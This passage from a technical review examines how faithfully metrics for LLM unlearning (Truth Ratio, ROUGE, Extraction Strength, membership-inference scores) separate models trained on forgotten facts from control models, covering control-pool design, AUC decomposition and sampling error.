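|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probability | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Extraction Strength | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Probability ranks model C below model A, even though C has learned the genre and A hasn't. The Truth Ratio is the same for B and C because the nine template words appear in both the correct and the false answer, so their probabilities cancel. It differs only slightly between models that have learned the genre and models that haven't, but the size of this gap doesn't affect an AUC. The template adds almost nothing to A's Extraction Strength, since a tester must supply nine of the ten words, including "Historical", before A can finish the sentence.

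Answers worded differently from the reference cause more trouble. A model that learned the genre from a biography might answer "Montenegro is known for historical fiction". That answer contains only three of the ten reference words, so its ROUGE score is 0.3, far below the 0.8 for a model that guessed the wrong genre in the reference's style. If the same model correctly completes the reference sentence given the first eight words, its Extraction Strength is 0.2, which is also low but still above model A's 0.1.

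The remaining four metrics (LOSS, ZLib, Min-K and Min-K++) are membership inference attacks, which measure how well a model's confidence separates forget-set answers from those in a holdout set about newly invented authors. Each attack scores a model with an AUC calculated over examples, and faithfulness is a second AUC calculated over models.

### From scores to a cut-off

A metric's faithfulness is the AUC of its scores on the two pools, and Chen and colleagues compute it in the same way for image-and-text models. The AUC describes the whole ranking but does not classify individual models. To classify them, Dorna and colleagues choose the cut-off that sorts the 60 control models into positive and negative with the fewest mistakes. In the earlier example, with positive scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and negative scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, a cut-off of 0.65 classifies five of the six models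 correctly, and no other cut-off does better. A model that scores 0.5 after unlearning would then count as unlearned, as would the positive control that scored 0.4, even though that control was trained on the facts.

This rule treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, and it assumes that models with and without the facts are equally common, because the pools are the same size. Someone who must certify that personal data is gone would probably worry more about clearing a model that still holds it, and would want a lower cut-off. Several cut-offs can also be equally good under this rule. In the example, any cut-off between 0.6 and 0.7 gives the same single mistake, but an unlearned model that scores 0.62 passes with a cut-off of 0.65 and fails with one of 0.61.

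Dorna and colleagues use the cut-offs to select models for stress tests, such as further training or storing the weights at lower precision. They start with about 400 models from eight unlearning methods. For each metric, they keep the models that score below its cut-off and have lost no more than 20% of their general usefulness. This makes sense because there is little reason to stress-test a model that has already failed the basic check. But each metric then has its own set of test models, so an error in its cut-off also affects its robustness score.

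The choice of cut-off can change whether an unlearning method counts as successful. Lee and colleagues ran the pool test on their metric, the Unlearning Depth Score. The score is 0 when the facts are intact inside the model and 1 when they are erased to the level of the retain-only model. The boundary between the pools was 0.77. They also scored one tuned model from each of eight unlearning methods.

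| Method | Unlearning Depth Score | Above 0.77? |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.871 | Yes |
| AltPO | 0.816 | Yes |
| SimNPO | 0.739 | No |
| IdkDPO | 0.686 | No |
| RMU | 0.667 | No |
| NPO | 0.619 | No |
| GradDiff | 0.515 | No |
| IdkNLL | 0.251 | No |

Only two of the eight count as erased. SimNPO misses by 0.03, but the boundary comes from 60 models, so a gap that small is weak evidence against it. IdkNLL would fail under any reasonable cut-off.

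### Faithfulness of the 12 metrics

The table lists the results Dorna and colleagues report. The last column converts each AUC into approximately how many of the 900 positive-negative pairs the metric puts in the wrong order, counting each tie as half a pair.

| Metric | Faithfulness (AUC) | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 45 |
| Min-K | 0.93 | 63 |
| LOSS | 0.93 | 63 |
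| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 72 |
| ZLib | 0.92 | 72 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.90 | 90 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 | 99 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.83 | 153 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 162 |
| Min-K++ | 0.81 | 171 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 189 |
| Paraphrased Probability | 0.71 | 261 |

The most informative comparison is between the top and bottom rows, Truth Ratio and Paraphrased Probability. Both use the probability of a reworded correct answer, but the Truth Ratio compares it with the probability of a false one, which raises the AUC from 0.71 to 0.95. The probability alone reflects the model's confidence in TOFU's phrasing as well as its facts, and the grid deliberately varies this confidence through the learning rate and the number of epochs. Min-K, LOSS and ZLib also use a comparison, between the forget set and the holdout set, which may explain why they do well. However, Min-K++ uses the same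 comparison and scores only 0.81, so including one does not guarantee a high AUC.

Rewording the reference answer improves ROUGE, from 0.79 to 0.89, but worsens Probability, from 0.82 to 0.71. ROUGE probably improves because a reworded reference shares fewer template words with a wrong answer in TOFU's style. For Probability, heavy training on one phrasing may make every other phrasing unlikely, even for a model that knows the fact.

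Jailbreak ROUGE uses an opening phrase meant to get past a refusal, but none of the 60 models had learned to refuse. The result therefore shows only that the phrase does no obvious harm, not whether it gets past refusals.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.03 for an AUC of 0.95 from pools of this size, and about 0.07 for an AUC of 0.71. The Truth Ratio's lead over Extraction Strength is therefore within the noise, but its lead over Paraphrased Probability is larger than the noise. The formula also assumes 60 independent models, but the checkpoints at epochs 5 and 10 probably come from the same run, which would leave about 30 separate runs. The grid has only one training seed for each combination of settings.

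Positive models that never learned the facts properly may cause some of ROUGE's errors, but they cannot explain its low scores. The Truth Ratio orders about 95% of the pairs correctly on the same 60 models, so most of the positive models must differ detectably from most of the negative ones, and ROUGE is failing to pick up some of those differences.

A single AUC also doesn't show which negative controls a metric's errors involve. The ten false-answer models are in 300 of the 900 pairs. If all 189 of ROUGE's wrongly ordered pairs were among them, ROUGE would misorder 63% of those pairs and none of the others. If the errors were spread evenly, it would misorder 21% of the pairs for each kind of negative control. The AUC would be 0.79 either way, but in the first case ROUGE would be worse than chance at telling a true answer from a false one in the same style.

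### An earlier test without known answers

Dorna and colleagues built on *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2025), in which Wang and colleagues compared four metrics: Probability, ROUGE, Exact Memorization and Extraction Strength. Wang and colleagues scored models before and after disturbances such as further training, jailbreak prompts and noise in the input. They judged a metric robust if the two sets of scores had a nearly linear relationship.

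Without controls, such a test cannot show whether a metric measures the right thing. A metric that responded only to answer style would pass if the disturbances did not change the style. Dorna and colleagues give the more extreme example of a metric that always returns the same value. No disturbance can change that value, but it contains no information about the model. They therefore require a metric to be both faithful and robust, and combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low.

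The two studies nevertheless agree that Extraction Strength is the best metric. It came out ahead in the comparison by Wang and colleagues and has the highest combined score, 0.85, in the later study. It ranks first there because of its robustness, since the Truth Ratio, Min-K and LOSS all have slightly higher faithfulness. These results give no reason to prefer it to the Truth Ratio for testing only whether an ordinary fine-tuned model has learned a set of facts.

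The pools cover one model size, one benchmark and one forget set, and Dorna and colleagues write that their findings need testing in more unlearning setups. They call faithfulness and robustness minimal requirements, so a good metric may need other properties too. In their conference presentation, they conclude that "no metric is truly faithful or robust". They also expect that researchers will have to add new adversarial models to the pools as metrics improve, because a metric that perfectly separates the current 60 models could still fail on a control built later.

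## Controls trained on false answers and on substitute text

The false-answer and celebrity-biography controls in the negative pool each match one kind of positive model more closely than a retain-only model does, but both still differ from the positive models in other ways. Chen and colleagues use the same two designs for models that take images as well as text.

### What false answers keep and what they change

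The closest counterpart of a false-answer control is a model trained on the same questions with the right answers. The same names and questions appear equally often in both training sets, and the answers are similar in length and follow the same template. If a metric scores the two models alike, it is probably responding to the questions or the template rather than the facts.

An invented example shows how three metrics behave. The question is what an author's father does for work and where, and the reference answer is "Her father works as a dietician in Seoul." One control is trained on an answer with a false job, and another on an answer with a false job and a false city. Each word counts as one token.

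| Answer the model learned | ROUGE-L | Exact Memorization | Extraction Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her father works as a dietician in Seoul. | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Her father works as a florist in Seoul. | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Her father works as a florist in Lisbon. | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

The control trained only on the false job scores 7/8 on ROUGE-L and Exact Memorization despite getting the job wrong. Its Extraction Strength is low because a tester must supply six of the eight words, including "dietician", before the model can finish the sentence correctly.

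Real models split long words into pieces, which can raise the scores of a model that hasn't learned the answer. Suppose "dietician" becomes three tokens and the full answer has ten. Exact Memorization supplies the correct preceding text at every step, so the control misses the first piece but can then complete the word. Its Exact Memorization score rises to 9/10. Its Extraction Strength also rises, from 0.25 to 0.40, because the tester now has to supply only six of the ten tokens.

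Extraction Strength also depends on where the fact sits in the sentence. If the reference were "Dietician is the job her father does in Seoul" and the control had learned the same sentence with "Florist", the tester would need to supply only the first of the nine words, and the control would score 0.89 without knowing the job. The metric gives little credit for learning the template when the fact comes near the end of the answer, as in "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction".

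### True facts inside false answers

"Florist in Seoul" is a poor false answer because the father does work in Seoul. The control has learned one of the target facts, which accounts for part of its 7/8 score. The control with both facts changed scores 6/8, which is a better estimate of the score due to the template alone.

A common way of writing false answers makes this leak likely. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for answers that change exactly one central fact and keep all the others. They use these answers to calculate the Truth Ratio, where a small change helps because everything except the altered fact cancels out. But a control trained on the same answers would learn every fact except the altered one. If the answers contained two facts on average, the control would learn about half of the target information and would no longer be a negative control.

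Scoring only the words that carry facts, as Lee and colleagues do, doesn't solve this. "Seoul" is one of those words, so the control with the false job would still get one of the two right. Changing every fact in the training answer that the question doesn't already reveal solves it, though the new answer resembles the original less closely.

Some questions have no suitable false answer. Lee and colleagues sorted 361 of the forget10 questions by type, and 21 were yes-or-no questions. The false answer to a yes-or-no question is the opposite of the true one, so a control that learns it holds the same information in reverse. These questions are only 6% of the total, so they have little effect on an average. Descriptive answers are a bigger problem because they make up 162 of the 361. For a question about how an author's childhood shaped her work, the true answer might mention empathy and the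 false one resilience, but both could be true of her.

False answers written one at a time can also contradict each other. One might give an author's birthplace as Oslo, while another describes her growing up in Lima as the child of lifelong Peruvians. A true profile is consistent, so a model can use some of its facts to predict others, but a control has to memorise each contradictory answer separately. Giving each forgotten author another author's complete profile would avoid these contradictions. However, TOFU's questions often mention book titles and other personal details, so whoever builds the control would have to edit the questions too, and any genre or birthplace the two authors shared would still be correct.

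### Misinformed and uninformed models

A retain-only model is uninformed about the forgotten authors, while a successful false-answer control is misinformed. The difference matters for the Truth Ratio.

To continue the example, suppose the metric's two answers differ only in the job, so that the other seven words cancel. Then

Truth Ratio = r / (1 + r), where r = [p(dietician) / p(false job)]^(1/8).

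In an invented example, an informed model gives "dietician" a probability of 0.90 and every other job 0.01. An uninformed model gives each job 0.02. A model trained on "florist" gives "florist" 0.90, the related job "gardener" 0.04, and both "plumber" and "dietician" 0.01. The result therefore depends on which false job the metric uses.

| False job in the metric | Informed | Uninformed | Misinformed |
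|---|---|---|---|
| Florist (same as in training) | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Gardener (similar) | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Plumber (unrelated) | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the metric and the training data share a false answer, the misinformed model scores well below the uninformed one, which makes separation look easier than it is. For example, a lightly trained positive model that never learned the job scores 0.50. It ties with an uninformed control, which counts as half a point towards the AUC. Against the misinformed control, which scores 0.36, it gets a full point, even though it has learned no more about the job than the uninformed model.

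The misinformed model does lack the fact, so the metric is right to rank it low. But an evaluator usually wants to know whether the metric can identify a model from which the fact is simply missing. The misinformed model is a fair substitute only for models produced by unlearning methods that replace facts with wrong ones.

AltPO trains the target model to prefer plausible alternative answers, which the model itself generates, over the true ones. Dorna and colleagues scored unlearned models on forgetting by combining four metrics, including the Truth Ratio. A higher score means the model shows less of the target information. AltPO scored 0.63, about twice the retain-only model's 0.31. This fits the idea that training on false answers makes a model show less of the target information than a model that never learned it. The evidence is weak, though, because AltPO also directly lowers the probability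 of the true answers, and two methods that use no alternative answers, NPO and GradDiff, also scored above the retain-only model, at 0.52 and 0.97.

Dorna and colleagues generated new false answers for training to avoid this overlap, but a new answer can still match one of the metric's by chance. If two language models draw from the same ten equally likely wrong jobs, and the metric uses five of them, a training answer has a one in two chance of matching. With 50 jobs, the chance falls to one in ten. Language models tend to repeat some answers, as GPT-4 did with birth years in TOFU's first draft, so the effective number of choices may be small.

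A control's scores may depend on how similar the test text is to its training text, even when the two don't match exactly. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) compares seven metrics on the text that a model was supposed to unlearn and on new text with related meaning but very different wording. Most of the metrics depended heavily on how close the test text was to the original, and the gap persisted when the unlearning was repeated with four random seeds. Those models had been through unlearning, so the result is only indirect evidence about controls, but it suggests that training a control on one false sentence might affect its scores on similar sentences much more than on distant ones. The wording of the questions matters too, because Dorna and colleagues test with reworded questions, and a control may give its false answer only to the original wording.

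Learning a false answer can have two opposite effects on metrics based on raw probability. Training on the questions makes the template more likely, while learning the false fact makes the true one less likely. Suppose a false-answer control gives each of the seven shared words a probability of 0.95 and "dietician" 0.01, while a retain-only model gives them 0.85 and 0.02. Their Probability scores are 0.54 and 0.53. An evaluator who saw only these scores might conclude that familiarity with the questions has no effect on the metric, although two effects have nearly cancelled.

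A cap on scores can stop a misinformed model from looking more ignorant than an uninformed one. Lee and colleagues cap their Unlearning Depth Score so that no model can score higher than the retain-only model. They list the cap as a limitation because it hides over-unlearning, but it is useful for comparing controls because a misinformed model can at best tie with an uninformed one. Evaluators could treat the Truth Ratio similarly by raising any value below the retain-only model's to that level. In the example, the misinformed model's 0.36 would become 0.50, and the lightly trained positive model would no longer beat it.

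### Substitute text

The celebrity biographies are the counterpart of the author biographies in the positive pool. They control for side effects of training on long prose. For example, a model trained on biographies might give longer answers. ROUGE-L recall does not penalize extra words, so a longer answer is more likely to score well whether or not it contains the fact.

To isolate the effect of the facts, the two sets of biographies should match in genre, number and length. Number and length determine how much training each model receives. Style and density of facts may also matter. Dorna and colleagues do not say who or what wrote the celebrity biographies. Gemini wrote the author biographies, and if it did not also write the celebrity ones, the two sets may differ in more than their subjects.

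The larger mismatch is that celebrities are real. The base model's pretraining data probably included text about many of them, whereas it contained nothing about TOFU's invented authors. This affects how much the model changes during training, because the training signal that raises the correct word's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If the model gives a film star's birthplace a probability of 0.80 and an invented author's birthplace a probability of 0.01, the signals are 0.20 and 0.99, so the signal for the invented author is about five times as strong.

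The same number of training steps may therefore change the celebrity control less than its positive counterpart. A metric that responds to how much training has changed a model, or to whether the model has recently learned about unfamiliar people, could separate the two without detecting any target fact. The mismatch may be slight for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that may know little about minor celebrities. A builder could check this by measuring the base model's error on both sets of biographies.

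MLLMU-Bench, the benchmark of invented profiles that Chen and colleagues use, also includes questions about celebrities to test whether unlearning has damaged other knowledge. A control trained on biographies of the same celebrities would do unusually well on those questions, so it would be a poor reference for that test.

Newly invented authors would be a closer match. Dorna and colleagues already generated some as holdout data for membership inference, using the same version of GPT-4 and the same prompts that produced TOFU. A control trained on the 180 retained authors and 20 new ones would learn about 200 invented people, as the target model does, and the base model would know none of them. Gemini could also turn the new profiles into biographies, as it did with the forgotten ones. The control would need another batch of authors, because training it on the existing holdout authors would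 make them useless as its holdout data.

New authors from the same generator might resemble the forgotten ones by chance, so a control trained on them could learn patterns that help it guess facts about the forgotten authors. This is a limited concern because the retained authors also come from that generator and the target model has learned from 200 of its profiles, so both models would pick up the same patterns. Neither pool study includes this control. The control also could not show whether a metric responds to the forgotten authors' names, because the new authors have different names.

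### Checking generated training data

Language models write most of this material because writing hundreds of false answers by hand is slow. A generated answer can be true by accident. For example, it might replace "dietician" with "nutritionist", which means nearly the same thing, or name a different award from the one in the reference answer when another question reveals that the author won both. The prompt used by Chen and colleagues supplies the question-answer pairs one at a time, so the language model cannot avoid the mistake about the award.

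Biographies can also omit facts. If Gemini left out a fifth of an author's facts, a positive model trained on the biography could not learn them, and a sound metric would be penalized for correctly giving that model a low score. The generator may also invent details. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o expand short answers for their positive pool, they told it to use only facts in the original pair and to add no names, dates or places. Such instructions help, but a language model does not always follow them. Celebrity biographies are the safest of the generated texts in this respect, because they could reveal a fact about an invented author only by coincidence.

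Automatic checks catch few of these errors. Chen and colleagues checked their evaluation answers for missing fields, empty text, incorrect numbers of answers and duplicates. They acknowledge that these checks do not establish that every answer is factually correct. A false answer such as "Her father works as a nutritionist in Seoul" would pass all four.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* uses a language model as a judge to catch reworded answers that standard metrics miss in unlearned models. A judge could also screen false answers before training by comparing each one with everything else known about the invented author. This is easier in TOFU than it would be for real people, because an author's 20 question-answer pairs contain all the facts that the test covers. A person could also read every false answer, since forget10 has only 400 pairs.

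A few accidentally true answers in the control's training data do little harm. If 20 of 400 false answers are actually true, and the Truth Ratio is 0.64 for facts a model knows and 0.50 for the rest, the control's average rises from 0.50 to 0.507. Systematic leaks matter much more. If a prompt leaves half the facts in every answer unchanged, the control learns half the facts it should not know, and longer training makes this worse.

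### Matching the control to the claim

The right control depends on the claim being tested. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues, 2026) tests three proposed uses in unlearning for Deep Perturbation Learning, a technique that makes small changes to training images based on an estimate of how training examples influence the model. Each use had its own control and pass criteria, set in advance. The experiments used a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 5,000 images to forget.

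| Claim about the altered images | Matched control | Seeds passed |
|---|---|---|
| They make a model forget | The same update with unaltered images | 0 of 3 |
| They protect accuracy while another method does the forgetting | Ordinary training on unaltered retained images | 1 of 3 |
| They give another unlearning method a faster start | Two simpler starting points | 0 of 3 |

The control showed that the claimed speedup came entirely from taking fewer refinement steps. In a run with one seed, an existing unlearning method called AMUN took 415 seconds. A version that started from the altered images and took a single refinement step at each stage took 248 seconds, or 40% less. The control, AMUN with its usual start and the same single step, took 184 seconds, so starting from the altered images made the process 35% slower.

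Wu and colleagues tested only image classifiers with randomly chosen forget sets, so their pass rates are weak evidence about language models. The reasoning behind their controls still applies to language models, because a control that suits one claim can be wrong for another.

A false-answer control helps show that a metric detects facts and not names, but it is the wrong reference for judging whether an unlearned model behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Khan and colleagues' retain-only models answered most forget-set questions correctly, partly by inference from the retained data. A false-answer control would have learned wrong answers to those questions, so scoring unlearned models on how closely they match it would reward over-unlearning.

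A pooled AUC also includes pairs of models that were not designed as matches, such as a positive model trained on biographies and a control trained on false answers. The control was trained on the test questions in TOFU's answer style, and the positive model was not. This pair is a useful hard case for a metric meant to detect facts in any form. However, if the metric ranks the pair wrongly, the cause could be the difference in format or the control's familiarity with the questions, and there is no way to tell which from the pooled score.

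Builders also need to check that a control learned what they intended. Deep Perturbation Learning is supposed to alter labels as well as images, but Wu and colleagues found that the change to the labels was too small to register in the 32-bit numbers that stored them. The labels stayed the same, so any effect in the runs that altered only labels came from ordinary fine-tuning. A false-answer control can fail similarly if it is trained too lightly to learn the false answers. It then behaves much like a retain-only model and barely tests whether a metric responds to familiar names. Builders can detect this by asking the control its training questions and counting how often it gives the false answer.

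The table shows which alternative explanations each design rules out when a positive model scores higher than the control. All four controls include the retain set in their training data.

| Alternative explanation | Retain-only | False answers | Celebrity biographies | New invented authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU's general answer style | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More training steps | Mostly | Yes | If number and length match | If number and length match |
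| Familiar names and questions | No | Yes | No | No |
| Training on biographies | No | No | Yes | If written as biographies |
| Learning about more unfamiliar people | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

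## How the mix of controls changes a metric's faithfulness score

A metric's faithfulness score is an average over all pairs of positive and negative controls, so it depends on which kinds of control the pools contain and how many of each.

Each pool has three variants of ten models, which split the 900 positive-negative pairs into nine blocks of 100. Each block has its own AUC. Because the blocks are the same size, the pooled AUC is their plain average:

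AUC = (AUC₁₁ + AUC₁₂ + … + AUC₃₃) / 9,

where AUCᵢⱼ compares positive variant i with negative variant j. Combining the three positive variants gives a shorter version, in which the pooled AUC is the average of three AUCs, one for each kind of negative control. If the variants differ in size, each AUC counts in proportion to its share of the pairs.

Suppose a metric perfectly separates the positive models from the retain-only models and from the models trained on celebrity biographies, but its AUC against the false-answer models is only 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Its pooled AUC is (1 + 1 + 0.46)/3 = 0.82. Removing the false-answer models would raise the pooled AUC to 1 without any change to the metric.

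The mix can also change which of two metrics looks better. Call this metric A, and suppose metric B has an AUC of 0.80 against every kind of negative control.

| Share of false-answer models in the negative pool | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One tenth | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| One third | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| One half | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| All | 0.46 | 0.80 |

Metric A leads until false-answer models make up about 37% of the negative pool. There is no particular reason to think equal shares match the errors an evaluator most needs to avoid. An evaluator who worries about mistaking familiarity with names for knowledge of facts should give the false-answer models more weight.

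### What a single score leaves open

The identity also sets a lower limit on a metric's AUC against any one kind of control. If the pooled AUC is A, the AUC against any one of the three kinds of negative control is at least 3A − 2, because the AUCs against the other two cannot exceed 1. For any one of the nine blocks, the lower limit is 9A − 8. The table applies these limits to four of the scores that Dorna and colleagues report.

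| Metric | Pooled AUC | Lowest possible against one kind of negative | Lowest possible in one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

Extraction Strength could therefore be perfect in eight blocks and have an AUC of 0.28 in the ninth. One likely weak block is the comparison of models trained on author biographies with models trained on false answers, because only the false-answer models have trained on questions about the forgotten authors. The Truth Ratio could not do as badly in any single block, but it could still be close to chance in one.

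Nobody has published a breakdown of AUC by variant. Dorna et al., Lee et al. and Chen et al. each report one pooled AUC per metric and histograms of the two pools. A breakdown for the original test would need no new training, because the 60 models are public.

### Sampling error

Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error of an AUC is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋),

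where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative models. Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score higher than one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives. They suggest the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

For an AUC of 0.92 with 30 models in each pool, Q₁ is 0.852, Q₂ is 0.882 and the standard error is 0.037. The 95% interval is about 0.85 to 0.99, which includes most of the better metrics in the original test. Separate scores for each type of control would be noisier. An AUC of 0.46 between 30 positives and ten false-answer models has a standard error of about 0.11, so it would be hard to distinguish from 0.6.

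The two checkpoints from each run are not independent. Counting each run once leaves 15 models on each side and raises the standard error for 0.92 to about 0.05. The learning rates also come from a fixed grid, so they do not represent random variation in how people train models.

A larger uncertainty comes from having only three training datasets on each side. More seeds would show how well a result holds for new models trained on the same six datasets, but not whether it would hold for a seventh, such as news articles about the forgotten authors.

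Comparisons between metrics need different treatment because the metrics score the same models. If a few positive models learned the facts poorly, they will lower the AUC of most metrics together, and this shared error cancels when one AUC is subtracted from another. The standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where r is the correlation between the errors of the two AUCs.

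Rewording the reference answer raised ROUGE's AUC in the original test from 0.79 (standard error 0.059) to 0.89 (standard error 0.044). If the two errors were uncorrelated, the difference would have a standard error of 0.073, and the gain of 0.10 could easily be chance. If their correlation were 0.7, the standard error would fall to 0.042, and the gain would be more than twice the standard error. The actual correlation is unknown, but a researcher with the individual scores could estimate the uncertainty by resampling the training runs with replacement, keeping both checkpoints of each run together, and recalculating both AUCs. Repeating this a few thousand times would show how much the difference varies.

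### A second run on the same design

Lee and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test with the same forget set, the same 1-billion-parameter model and 30 models in each pool. The table shows their results beside the original ones. The last column gives results for shared metrics from the image-and-text version by Chen and colleagues.

| Metric | Original test | Second run | Images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
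| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.947 | 0.814 |
| Min-K | 0.93 | 0.907 | 0.816 |
| LOSS | 0.93 | 0.902 | 0.813 |
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.891 | – |
| ZLib | 0.92 | 0.867 | 0.826 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.90 | 0.817 | – |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 | 0.832 | – |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.83 | 0.757 | – |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.816 | 0.924 |
| Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.816 | 0.586 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.722 | 0.870 |
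| Paraphrased Probability | 0.71 | 0.707 | – |

The metrics ranked in nearly the same order in both text runs, with the same five at the top and ROUGE and Paraphrased Probability at the bottom. However, Exact Memorization's score fell from 0.90 to 0.817, which means it misordered about 75 more of the 900 pairs. If all of these involved one kind of negative control, the AUC against that kind would have fallen by 0.25. The scores for all three versions of ROUGE fell by 0.06 or 0.07.

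Chance could explain these drops only if the two studies scored different models. If Lee and colleagues trained their own pools, the difference for Exact Memorization has a standard error of about 0.07, so a drop of 0.083 could be due to chance. But Truth Ratio, Probability and Paraphrased Probability all match the original results to two decimal places. Such a match would be unlikely with 60 newly trained models, so the two studies probably scored the same or nearly the same models. In that case the drops must come from differences in how the studies calculated the metrics.

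Such differences could have several sources. Lee and colleagues let models generate up to 200 tokens for ROUGE, and changing this limit can change a recall score. Their membership tests depend on which holdout questions they used. They define Paraphrased ROUGE with a reworded reference answer in their paper but with a reworded prompt on their project page. None of this explains the difference in Exact Memorization, which uses the same token predictions as Probability. That difference could come from which tokens count towards the score, such as the marker that ends an answer.

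The second run also added eight metrics, and the study's own Unlearning Depth Score had the highest AUC, 0.971. Its lead of 0.024 over the Truth Ratio amounts to about 22 pairs. The standard error of the difference would be 0.038 if the errors were uncorrelated and 0.018 if their correlation were 0.8, so the lead is not convincing in either case.

### The test with images and text

Chen and colleagues applied the design to MLLMU-Bench and LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that takes images and text. They trained the model on six variants of the benchmark at five learning rates, which gives 30 runs, or 15 on each side. But the pools must have contained a different number of models, because with 15 on each side an AUC can only be a multiple of 1/450, and no such multiple rounds to 0.910 or 0.626, two of the published values. Saving two checkpoints from each run, as in the original test, would give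 30 on each side and allow those values.

The KS-Test had the highest AUC, 0.991. It measures how far a model's distribution of Truth Ratios, calculated for each question, differs from that of a retain-only model. BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences, had an AUC of 0.910. The AUC was 0.626 for Cloze, the accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions, and 0.604 for classification accuracy. With 30 models on each side, a useless metric's AUC would average 0.5 with a standard error of 0.075, so these last two results are weak evidence that the metrics detect anything.

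The metrics rank very differently here than in the text results. Probability and ROUGE rose, while the Truth Ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.814, a gap of about two standard errors. The model, the benchmark and the use of images all changed, so the results cannot isolate a cause, but some differences in the controls are consistent with the shift.

In the original test, one third of the positive models trained on reworded answers and another third on Wikipedia-style biographies. Chen and colleagues describe rewording the questions and expanding the answers to two or three sentences. If those texts are their second and third positive variants, two thirds of their positive models trained on the original answers. A metric that responded only to the exact wording of the answers would then have an AUC of (1 + 1 + ½)/3, or 0.83, compared with 0.67 in the original test. This could help explain the higher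 scores of ROUGE and Probability, and perhaps BLEU's high score.

Weak learning is another likely cause. When Chen and colleagues compared unlearning methods on the same benchmark, they also scored a model trained on all the data and one trained only on the retain set.

| Measure | Trained on everything | Retain-only |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze accuracy, forget set (%) | 13.54 | 12.50 |
| Cloze accuracy, separate test set (%) | 11.46 | 13.54 |
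| Classification accuracy, forget set (%) | 38.78 | 36.73 |
| Classification accuracy, separate test set (%) | 27.35 | 40.41 |
| Probability of the reference answer | 0.499 | 0.254 |

Training on the forget set nearly doubled the probability of the reference answers but hardly improved the model's ability to fill in blanks, and the retain-only model did better on the separate questions. Khan and colleagues rejected this benchmark because their target model also knew too little of the forget set. If the positive models in the pools learned as little, Cloze's low AUC is due to the controls at least as much as to the metric.

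Such training could also teach a model the phrasing of the answers better than their facts. That would favour Probability over the Truth Ratio, where the phrasing largely cancels out. But phrasing cannot be the whole explanation. If the three kinds of negative control are equally common, Probability's overall AUC of 0.924 means that its AUC against the false-answer models, which also learned the phrasing, is at least 0.77.

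The direction of the Truth Ratio is also unclear. Chen and colleagues count a higher value as better forgetting when they rank unlearning methods. By this rule, the model trained on everything (0.570) looks more thoroughly unlearned than the retain-only model (0.452), which was not trained on the forget set. Reversing a metric's direction turns an AUC of 0.814 into 0.186, so the faithfulness test probably either used the opposite direction or included models that behaved differently from these two.

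### Metrics that use a retain-only reference

The KS-Test and the Unlearning Depth Score ranked first in their respective studies, and both compare the model under test with a retain-only model. A third of the negative pool are also models trained only on the retain set. This looks circular because other retain-only models should be easy to recognise with a metric that measures resemblance to a retain-only model.

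The reference model may itself belong to the negative pool, which is the simplest form of the problem. Its distance from itself is zero, so it would rank below every positive model with a nonzero distance. But one model accounts for only 30 of the 900 pairs, so it would raise the AUC of a metric otherwise at chance from 0.50 to about 0.52.

Resemblance among the ten retain-only models could matter more, but the decomposition limits its effect. Even if resemblance alone gave the metric a perfect AUC against these models, its average AUC against the other two kinds of negative control would have to be (3A − 1)/2, where A is the overall AUC. This is 0.987 for the KS-Test, if its variants are equal in size, and 0.957 for the Unlearning Depth Score. The other negative models also trained on the retain set, but so did every positive model, so the shared data cannot separate the two pools. This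 kind of circularity therefore cannot explain most of either result.

Some retain-referenced metrics also have low faithfulness scores. Lee and colleagues tested CKA, which compares how two models arrange their internal representations of the same text, and Fisher, which compares how sensitive the models' predictions are to small changes in their weights. CKA scored only 0.648 and Fisher 0.712, so using a reference from the same family as the negative controls does not guarantee a high score.

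The same study also rescaled four membership metrics by their distance from the retain-only model's value, but the results are limited evidence on whether this reference gives an unfair advantage. The AUC changed from 0.902 to 0.891 for LOSS, from 0.867 to 0.870 for ZLib, from 0.907 to 0.891 for Min-K and from 0.816 to 0.799 for Min-K++. An unfair advantage might have raised these scores, but rescaling had little chance of doing so. Models above the reference value stay in the same order as under the raw score, so the order can change only when some models fall below it.

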